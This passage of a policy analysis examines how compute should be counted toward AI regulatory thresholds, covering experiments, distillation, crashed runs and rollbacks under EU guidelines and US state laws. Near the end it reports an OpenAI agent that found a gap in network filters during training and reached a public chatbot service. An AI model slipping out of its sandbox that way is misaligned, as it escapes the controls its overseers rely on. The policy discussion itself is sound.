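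The Forum uses a different standard for recomputing intermediate results, which it excludes because it doesn't make the resulting model more capable. By that standard, sweeps and ablations would count, because developers run them to get a more capable model.

Two other Forum recommendations also narrow what developers report. The Forum would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, a much tighter limit than 20%. When several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, it would have the developer report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. The brief does not mention synthetic data or teacher models.

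Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that exclusions like these would let developers leave substantial parts of their work uncounted. Their first principle is to count all the compute a developer actually spends upstream of the final system, even if the work was unnecessary in theory or took place far from the final run. They would count data curation and teacher models, and they object specifically to excluding recomputation and discarded branches.

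Casper and colleagues use distillation as their main example of a loophole. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, yet the widely quoted $5.6 million leaves out the cost of training R1. They warn that an accounting standard may be of little use if it doesn't close this loophole. They credit the Commission with counting teacher models, but they were writing about a draft of its guidelines. The final version exempts the training of teachers, so the loophole is at least partly open in the EU too.

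The choice of rule can change the total several times over. Final runs took 17.8% of the chip-hours for Olmo 3. If the 400-billion-parameter model's final run took the same share of its project's compute, the project would total 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 3.6 × 10²⁵ for the final run alone. If all the other work ran at half the final run's utilisation, the project would still total about 1.2 × 10²⁶. In both cases, the developer would cross a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP if it counted everything, but would be well below it if it counted only the final run.

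Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute used to create open resources that a developer obtained for free, because anyone can use those. A regulator might still want to count the compute for resources that the developer itself had released within, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model, download it again, finish training it and leave the earlier training out of its count.

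They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the accounting does not discourage it. Their examples include filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data and fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests. The developer would have to show that the work did not also enhance capabilities. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety techniques because it is often hard to separate safety from capability, and some techniques improve both. The disagreement would matter more under a cap, because labelling an experiment as safety work would free up compute for more training, whereas under a reporting threshold it saves the developer some paperwork.

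Casper and colleagues admit that basic research is a grey area in this scheme. They leave open whether research on a technique should count if the developer later uses that technique in a model. They regard some ambiguity as inevitable because research inside a company is never completely separate from product work.

A sweep for one planned model is clearly upstream of that model, but suppose a company uses 10²⁴ FLOP to test a training algorithm and then uses the algorithm in four models. Counting the full amount toward each model counts the same work four times, while dividing it by four requires knowing in advance how many models will use the algorithm. Casper and colleagues offer no rule for dividing such compute among models.

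Instead, they would require itemised reports. For each activity in data curation, pre-training, fine-tuning or testing, the developer would describe the work and its purpose, show how it calculated the compute, and justify any estimate or exemption. A regulator could then see what the developer had left out and challenge the decision, which is impossible when the developer reports a single total. Itemised reports would still leave open whether basic research counts. They would also create more paperwork and some risk that sensitive information leaks.

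### US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that now use essentially the same definition. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. That total "shall include" compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.

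The definition does not mention experiments, failed runs, synthetic data or teacher models. The natural reading leaves experiments out, because the law covers the computing power used to train a particular model, and a sweep trains other models. But the list that follows "shall include" is not explicitly exhaustive, so a regulator could argue that more belongs in the total. The references to a "training run" and to modifications of an existing model make that argument hard to win.

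California could still change the definition. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update it. The department has to consider how simple the test is to apply and whether outsiders can verify the result. Both probably favour a narrow count, since a few large runs are easier to check than thousands of small ones.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally used a different definition. To qualify as a frontier model, a model had to take more than 10²⁶ operations to train and have a "compute cost" above $100 million. The bill defined compute cost as the cost of the compute used in "the final training run", at average published cloud prices in the United States, so the dollar figure excluded experiments. It didn't define which operations counted toward the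 10²⁶ threshold, so its treatment of experiments there was as unclear as California's.

At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation on H800 chips, 10²⁶ operations cost about $220 million, so any model that passed the operations test would also have passed the dollar test. The dollar test would have exempted such a model only if the price had fallen below about 90 cents per chip-hour. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the rules, because a developer can trade one against the other. New York required both, so a developer could have avoided the rules by staying below either threshold.

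Under the bill's original text, a model distilled from a frontier model would also have counted as a frontier model if its own final run cost more than $5 million. The bill did not add the teacher model's compute to the student's, but a student model could still have been covered even if it was relatively cheap to train.

A threshold also applied to each developer's total spending. A "large developer" had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in aggregate on compute costs for frontier models. This total also left out experiments, because "compute cost" meant the cost of final runs.

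New York replaced these definitions before they took effect. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original article and adopts California's wording for frontier models, which doesn't mention compute cost. The amendment also drops the distillation rule, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that a $500 million revenue test replaced the developer's compute total. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

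The new wording is broader than the old one in one respect. Cooley notes that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can now put a model over the threshold even if its pre-training stayed below it. This could matter more than the loss of the dollar test, since developers are spending more on post-training. The new wording still covers only training that went into the model itself.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies the California definition. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

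A narrow count matters in practice because some leading models are now below 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish's figure for Claude models covers roughly the compute that the three states count, so most of Anthropic's 2026 releases are not "frontier models" under the state laws. Counting the experiments behind them could well change that. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

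Federal rules currently contain no competing definition. The federal government revoked the 2023 executive order and rescinded its 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export-control rule that covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but gave no compute figure. Crowell & Moring report that it left the decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

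### How the rules compare

In the table, a failed run is one whose weights the developer discards, and "silent" means the text does not address that kind of work. The entries for New York's original text describe its dollar test, because its operations test did not address any of the five kinds of work.

| Type of work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | New York, as passed in 2025 | California, Illinois and New York as amended |
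|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeps | Out, if only humans learn from them | Out | Out | In | Out | Silent |
| Ablations | Out, if only humans learn from them | Out; unclear for copies of the real model | Out | In; basic research is a grey area | Out | Silent |
| Failed runs | Out, if only humans learn from them | Out | Out | In | Out | Silent |
| Discarded synthetic data | In, if non-public and part of the batch is used; out, if the whole experiment fails | Out, unless the data depends on the model's current state | Silent | In | Out | Silent |
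| Teacher models | Training out; generating non-public data in | Training out if the teacher is frozen; outputs made for a specific student in | Silent | In, unless open and free | Teacher's compute out; student covered separately above $5 million | Silent |

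## Do experiments make a model more capable if their weights are thrown away?

Experiments can make later models more capable even if their weights are thrown away, because developers use the measurements to choose those models' size, settings and design. The gain can be equivalent to tens of thousands of times the compute the experiments used. This gain alone doesn't settle whether a cap should count experiments, because the same measurements can improve many models at several companies, and some of the field's most valuable findings took very little compute.

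### How small runs improve a large one

Suppose a developer has 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for one run and must decide how big to make the model. A bigger model learns more from each token, but each token costs more, so the budget covers less text. To find the best balance, the developer trains small models of several sizes on different amounts of text, records the final loss of each, and fits a formula to the results. The best-known version comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

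loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict language perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the amount of text grows. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Other developers refit the constants for their own data and designs.

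With these values, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens should reach a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. A 400-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens should reach 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 1.82. The developer can therefore compare many possible large models that fit the budget, without training any of them, and build the one with the lowest predicted loss.

DeepMind's own models show how much this can matter. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. After the study, it trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The two runs took similar amounts of compute, 5.0 × 10²³ and 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the six-operations formula, but Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. The improvement came from a better choice of size, not from reusing the small models' weights.

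Learning rates must be extrapolated differently, because the best rate usually changes as a network gets wider. The developer picks a rule for how the rate should change, runs a sweep on a small model, checks the rule at one or two intermediate sizes, and applies it to the large model. Under one common rule, the rate for most of the network is inversely proportional to width. If 0.004 works best at a width of 2,000, the developer would use 0.0005 at a width of 16,000. A twenty-run sweep of the 400-billion-parameter model would take 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 2.4 × 10²¹ for a 1-billion-parameter model.

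Finding reliable rules can itself take a lot of compute. For *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), researchers mostly at Google DeepMind trained tens of thousands of models in fourteen sizes, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters. They tried more than a dozen learning rates with three optimisers, the procedures that turn errors into parameter changes. They found that learning rates could carry over from small to large models under all four network set-ups they compared. In *Calculating the Cost of a Google Deepmind Paper* (2024), a blogger called 152334H calculated that the runs took 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, which would cost $12.9 million at $3 per H100-hour. That is more compute than DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. The average run took under 10²¹ FLOP, so even a strict per-run cap would have allowed most of the study.

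An ablation tests something narrower, such as whether a new component is worth having. Researchers often express the result as a compute-equivalent gain. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) measures this by how much more compute the old design would need to reach the same loss. Suppose a change lowers the loss of the 1-billion-parameter model from 2.58 to 2.555. By Hoffmann's formula, the old design would need 10% more parameters and 10% more text to match that, or 21% more compute. If the gain also held for the 400-billion-parameter model, it would be worth about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two experiments together took 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, though a careful developer would repeat them because such a small difference could be due to chance.

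### Why one might leave experiments out

The argument for exclusion starts from the fact that experiments produce knowledge, which any number of models can use. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours strict international limits on AI. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 innovations he listed for V3 and took the rest from others' work. Barnett suspects that even 5 is too high, because developers tend to cite their own work.

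Nearly every language model also relies on the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Barnett estimates that all the training runs in the original paper, ablations included, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Adding that amount to every later model would count the same work thousands of times and give a regulator no information about any of them. The amount is also negligible, about a millionth of the compute used in the 400-billion-parameter run.

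Counting experiments could also give companies a reason to publish less, or to wait for others to do the research. A company that tested a method and published it would use up part of its cap, while a competitor could read the paper and use the method without using any of its own cap on the tests.

These points hardly apply to a secret sweep for one planned model. The double counting also arises only when a rule assigns compute to individual models. A rule that totals all the compute a developer uses in a year counts each operation once, whatever the developer learns from it.

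### Why a cap on final runs weakens over time

The case for counting experiments is that they raise what every later operation achieves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this "software progress" as needing less training compute to reach the same level of capability, thanks to better algorithms and data. One can write it as a multiplication:

effective compute = A × C

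Here C is the number of operations in the final run, and A is the efficiency of the methods compared with some starting year. (This A is unrelated to the constant in the loss formula.) A cap on the final run limits C, but A can still grow.

Estimates of that growth differ a good deal. Barnett cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates a factor of about 3.5, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about six.

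Most tests of AI models become too easy within months or a few years, so old and new models are rarely scored on the same ones. To compare them, Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and fitted both to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. This puts all the models on one scale, so researchers can compare how much compute different generations needed to reach the same capability. The method treats capability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues admit is a simplification. Claude models, for instance, do better on a coding test than their overall capability predicts.

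On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gap of about a year of progress at the frontier, although OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's.

At such rates, a run at the strictest proposed cap, 10²⁴ FLOP per run, could eventually match a model that takes 36 times as much compute with today's methods, like the 400-billion-parameter example. The next table shows how long that would take.

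| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 years |
| 3.5× | 2.9 years |
| 6× | 2 years |
| 60× | 10 to 11 months |

The last row uses the figure in the title of a LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. A commenter objects that the result depends on a few models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers could match such models with much less compute, without any great advance at the frontier. The objection is fair, but a regulator who bases a cap on an inefficient model would still face the problem that later developers could match it with less compute.

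All these rates come from years when developers were rapidly increasing both their training runs and their experiments. A cap might therefore slow the efficiency gains as well, especially if it covers experiments. The size of the slowdown would depend on how much compute it takes to find better methods.

### How much compute does a better method take to find?

Barnett's study is the most direct attempt to answer this. For each of the 36 innovations, he estimated the compute for every model trained for the original paper and added up the results. When a paper gave too little detail, he sometimes got figures from its authors. He also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some innovations need many chips for only a short time.

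| Innovation | What it does | Compute for the paper's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| AdamW | Controls how training updates parameters | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Transformer | The basic network design | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| RMSNorm | Keeps signals inside the network at a stable size | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step of the Transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
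| ZeRO | Divides a model's training state among many chips | Negligible |

Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could show that they worked without training a whole model. The work still required hardware, and the ZeRO researchers used chips with a combined speed equal to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many innovations would have been possible under a cap on each project's total operations. Researchers could still have developed about half under a cap equal to the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 (on the order of 10²¹ FLOP), and about half under a limit of eight H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. These caps cover all the experiments in a paper together, so a per-run cap at the same level would have blocked fewer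 innovations.

The totals leave out failed and preliminary experiments that the researchers never published, later work to confirm that a method still helps in larger models, and innovations that closed companies keep secret. But researchers under a cap would probably use less compute, by choosing smaller models or stopping unpromising runs early. Barnett therefore treats his figures as a lower limit on the compute researchers used, but not on what they needed.

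The compute requirements are also growing, by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4) among innovations that needed more than negligible compute. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. The Google DeepMind sweep study, which isn't in his catalogue, had already used five times that amount by 2024. A cap on experiments could therefore restrict future research more than it would have restricted past research.

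Barnett's main result weights every innovation equally, whether it improved efficiency by 5% or tenfold. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, looked at the size of the gains in a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter. The post summarises *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), his team's preprint on whether language models would keep improving if computing power stayed at its current level.

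His team separated innovations that help at any scale from those that help mainly in large models. They tested several on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three that help at any scale, including FlashAttention, together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. Drawing on the literature, Josephson estimates the Transformer's gain at 10 to 50 or more, but only with enough compute. He attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gains to innovations that depend on scale, nearly all of them the Transformer and its derivatives.

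*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, also finds that a few large advances matter more than the many small ones. It estimates that mixture-of-experts gave a gain of two to three times, while five other changes to architecture and training together gave less than 1.5 times.

Josephson concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The Transformer fits this claim better for validation than for development. Barnett estimates that its inventors used a third as much compute as a single 1-billion-parameter experiment. The advance that gained most from scale was therefore also among those that took the least compute to discover. A strict cap on experiments would not have prevented its invention, but it could have delayed the discovery of how well it works in large models.

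Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, shows how such a delay can happen. In 2019, when memory was not a serious constraint, researchers tested it mainly on small models, and the benefit wasn't obvious until models grew. Josephson thinks companies can now identify most methods of this kind with mid-sized experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s running for a week at 40% utilisation perform about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. That is well below the strictest proposed limit on a single run, but such runs would add up quickly under a cap on a developer's total compute.

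The team tested at only one small scale, so the division between the two groups rests largely on the literature. The tests also measured pre-training loss and did not cover post-training.

Methods whose benefits depend on scale also affect how quickly a cap on final runs would weaken. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture-of-experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 at 10²⁵. A researcher who measured the gain after a large increase in training compute would find a factor of 4, although a developer whose runs had stayed small would have gained only 10%.

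Davidson considers what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while hardware stayed fixed, and a cap also holds compute fixed. In another of his examples, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ a year later. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the second model, which suggests an efficiency gain of 3.3. That overstates the gain at fixed compute, which is 2.5 when the company compares both sets of methods at 10²⁵ FLOP. He guesses that companies measure progress every few months, which would keep the overstatement small. Scale dependence would slow the weakening of a cap but not stop it. At a gain of 2.5 a year, the strictest cap would take 3.9 years to weaken by a factor of 36, instead of three years at 3.3.

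Whitfill and colleagues reach a conclusion that is harder to square with Barnett's. They model the time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent completes half the time. In their model it depends on effective compute, and the efficiency of methods improves at a speed set by experimental compute. Once growth has settled down:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + λ/β × growth of experimental compute)

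All the growth rates are logarithmic. γ is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, λ is how strongly research responds to experiments, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the growth of both kinds of compute halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 if past trends continued.

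Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and that experiments make an operation 3.5 times as effective each year. A cap on final runs alone would stop the growth in training compute but not the gains from experiments, so by the equation the time horizon would keep growing at about 47% of its former rate. If the cap also froze experimental compute, methods would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

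However, Whitfill and colleagues assumed the link between experiments and progress, which matters most here, and did not test it. They tested whether the time horizon responds steadily to training compute when methods stay the same, and found that it roughly did in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They left researchers out of their main model for simplicity and because compute may be the main bottleneck, and they say this assumption is open to dispute.

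Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which labour also matters. Software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. Doubling compute alone would speed up progress by 37%. If AI agents multiplied labour by ten while compute stayed fixed, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast, whereas under the main model of Whitfill and colleagues the pace would not change.

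Tadepalli was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that more productive researchers give a company a reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Once he allows for that, AI's share falls below half. He thinks this favours rules that restrict R&D compute. Neither figure is very certain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

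The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. Barnett counts published ideas that needed little compute, while Whitfill and colleagues model the overall rate of progress, which also depends on failed attempts and large-scale validation. A field could produce many ideas that need little compute and still need a lot of it to find out which ones work. The remaining disagreement is about how far researchers, human or AI, could make up for scarce compute by choosing better experiments, and no one has tested that under an actual cap. The evidence suggests that counting experiments toward a cap would slow progress more than capping final runs alone, but probably wouldn't stop it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that one such limit would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year.

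### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that caps on final runs are already weakening considerably. Kaplan's essay, which reports that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, also gives Anthropic's pre-training losses since the first Claude. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and then to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225. Anthropic measures loss on its own scale, so these numbers are not comparable with the earlier ones from Hoffmann's formula.

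Some of the progress doesn't show up in the loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had losses of about 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. Developers find good ways of doing reinforcement learning largely by experiment, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on any single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

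Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to You. If half of that went to R&D, it would have paid for more than twenty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, at about $220 million each. A per-run cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would not restrict most of that R&D.

The disclosure covers most but not all of the Claude models released in 2026. A commenter on backslashN's post points out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic also has an interest in how people read the figures because it is arguing for particular regulations, though its proposal would increase its own obligations. According to IT之家, it has recommended since June 2026 that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ FLOP, and McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A lower threshold would cover more models but would still not count the experiments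 behind them. McCandlish wants regulators to consider the speed of AI-assisted research as well as the size of single runs, because AI systems that work on algorithms could speed up progress without larger runs.

### When AI agents run the experiments

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, gave this kind of work to language-model agents. An agent read the results of earlier trials, proposed a change, edited the training code and submitted it. A separate program, which the agents could not edit, measured the result and added it to a shared record for the next agent. People chose the tasks, starting code and agents' roles, but they did not select proposals, edit code or repair failures once a search began.

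The three main searches comprised 1,197 trials:

| Task | Trials | Best result compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Train a language model that fits in 16 megabytes | 900 | Loss 0.81% lower |
| Pre-train a small language model within a fixed budget | 200 | Benchmark score 38.7% higher |
| Train an image classifier to 96% accuracy | 97 | Training time 4.59% shorter |

In the second task, an agent found a slow step and replaced it with a faster version. Later agents used the time saved to train on more text, which raised the score. Ning and colleagues note that the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as original as the Transformer. The models were also tiny by commercial standards, so the study doesn't show that agents could run a frontier company's research.

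Each trial in the first task had ten minutes on eight H100s, so all 900 used at most 1,200 chip-hours, or about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is a little less than the compute for the twenty-run sweep of 1-billion-parameter models, and it excludes the compute for running the agents.

Only 45 of the 1,197 trials produced an improvement that the agents kept. Another 592 ran properly without improving anything, and the rest crashed or broke a rule. These unsuccessful runs would count as failed experiments, but later agents read about them, and that record helped produce the final recipe. In a comparison of 200-trial searches on the first task, agents with access to earlier results found 16 improvements, while agents without access found 3.

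The European Commission's guidelines exclude compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". But in a search like this one, an agent can act on a trial's results without any person learning from them. Read literally, the exclusion would not cover these trials, so the provider might have to count all of them, and perhaps the compute used to run the agents too.

One can also read the phrase according to its purpose. The Commission counts data and weights that enter a model but leaves out research that only informs later decisions. An agent's notes inform decisions in the same way as a researcher's, and the discarded weights still don't enter the model. On that reading, automating a sweep should not change its status, especially if a person reads the final recipe and decides whether to use it. If automation did change the status, a provider could avoid the count by having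 an employee approve each trial.

If the developer trains a later model on the agents' logs, the logs would be synthetic data, and the compute that generated them would probably count against the cap. It is less clear whether that would include the training runs the logs describe or only the compute the agents used to write them.

Automation also weakens the argument for excluding experiments because they are hard to assign to a particular model. Ning and colleagues recorded which earlier results each agent saw, so a regulator could in principle trace a recipe back to the trials that led to it. If four models used that recipe, the regulator would still have to decide how to divide the compute among them. It is unclear from the Commission's wording whether the exclusion covers what an AI agent learns from experiments, and the question will affect more compute as agents take over more of the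 research.

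## Should restarts, crashed runs and abandoned models count?

Large training runs crash, go wrong and sometimes end without a released model. The compute involved ranges from a few per cent of one run, for steps repeated after hardware crashes, to several times the run, when a developer trains several full-size models and keeps one. The case for not counting this compute towards the cap is strongest for crashes, which are accidents and add nothing to the model, and much weaker for runs whose weights or outputs the developer later uses.

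### Steps repeated after a crash

The chips in a training run work in step, so a single failed chip can stop the whole job and force a restart from the last saved state. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, lists 466 interruptions in 54 days of training the 405-billion-parameter model. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or changes to the settings or data. Meta attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant work by engineers.

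Despite the interruptions, the cluster spent over 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, so Meta lost at most 130 hours of the 54 days, or about 17 minutes per interruption. Some of that was idle time while the job restarted, so the repeated operations made up less than a tenth of the total.

Older runs were less reliable. Meta's published records show over 40 interruptions in two weeks of training OPT-175B, a 2022 model, on 992 chips, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). More recently, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reached 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

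A crash erases the work done since the last save, so the amount lost depends on how often the developer saves. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an open project that trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 chips and had hardware trouble almost every week. The team saved the model's state 360 times. If the saves were evenly spaced, a crash could erase at most about 0.3% of the training.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has to repeat 10% of it. The hardware performs 8.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but the six-operations formula still gives 8 × 10²⁵. The difference is well within the 30% error that the European Commission accepts. Under a cap of 8.5 × 10²⁵, though, the run would be legal only under the formula.

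The Commission's guidelines don't specify which figure is right. Their general formula multiplies the operations in one pass by the number of passes "made during training", which seems to include repeats. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model trains on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, and every pass counts. But each of those passes changed the final model, whereas a crash erases the changes made since the last save.

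The main argument against counting repeated steps is that the model ends up about where it would have been if no chip had failed. Counting them also penalises developers with less reliable hardware. Casper and colleagues, however, want to count all the compute a developer actually uses, including unnecessary multiplications by zero that the hardware performs. Under that principle, repeated steps count too, and a regulator doesn't have to work out which steps were repeats.

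Developers also repeat some computation deliberately, to save memory. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, which the computer needs again when it works backward from the error. Developers often discard these and recompute them when needed. Doing this throughout the network adds roughly one more forward pass, or two operations per parameter per token on top of the usual six. That would raise a run from 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 1.07 × 10²⁶, even if it never crashed.

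The Frontier Model Forum excludes recomputation because it adds nothing to the model's capability. The same reasoning would exclude repeated steps, although the Forum's brief doesn't mention them. The two still differ for a regulator, because recomputation is a design choice that adds a predictable amount of compute to every step, while repeats are accidents that show up only in the records of the run.

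### Rollbacks after a training fault

Sometimes the hardware keeps running but the training goes wrong. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) gives three reasons to restart a job: an error, the job getting stuck, and an anomaly such as a loss spike (a sudden rise in the loss that doesn't soon reverse). Repeating the same steps could produce the same spike, so developers usually go back to a state from before it and change something, perhaps skipping some of the text or lowering the learning rate.

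Hardware can cause these faults too. In silent data corruption, a chip produces wrong numbers without an error message. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) explains that this can make the loss diverge abruptly and that engineers often can't reproduce the fault quickly. ByteDance's system looks for a fivefold jump in the loss or in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes as the parameters change. By the time the jump appears, the fault has damaged the model, so the developer has to discard more than the last few steps.

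Some large runs avoid the problem. Meta saw few loss spikes while training Llama 3 and never had to intervene to correct a divergence.

As with a crash, nothing from the discarded stretch remains in the final weights. But here the developer has learned something and changed the training because of it, which makes the stretch look more like a failed experiment. ByteDance's records mix failures with deliberate interruptions. Besides the 38,236 explicit and 5,948 less obvious failures that *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites, they include 9,582 manual interruptions, about 18% of all incidents. Most of these were made to improve the code's performance or test new configurations. They probably wasted little compute in most cases, since ByteDance counts only the time needed to restart as unproductive.

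An exemption for rollbacks could still hide a lot of training. A developer could train for 5% of an 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP run with one setting, go back, try four other settings for the same stretch, and continue from the best. The four discarded stretches would use 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the planned run. This is a hyperparameter sweep on the real model, and calling each discarded attempt a "rollback" would keep it out of the count. It seems safer to count rollbacks, since only the developer knows why it went back.

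### Runs abandoned early

Large training runs can fail. In December 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had done at least two large runs for the model it then planned to call GPT-5, and that each had fallen short of its researchers' hopes.

Suppose a developer stops an 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run at 40% because the loss has stalled, and wants to start again with a better design. It has already used 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP covers the whole project, the remaining 6.8 × 10²⁵ is too little for a second run of the same size but enough to finish the flawed model, which needs another 4.8 × 10²⁵. Counting abandoned runs can therefore push developers to complete models they would rather drop.

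The argument for counting an abandoned run is that it is no different from a final run until it stops. At 40%, this run has used nearly as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B took in total, and the developer has saved a working model.

A model can also pose risks before it is released. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network filters during a training run and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A cap that applied only to released models would not address these earlier risks.

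### Abandoned weights that return

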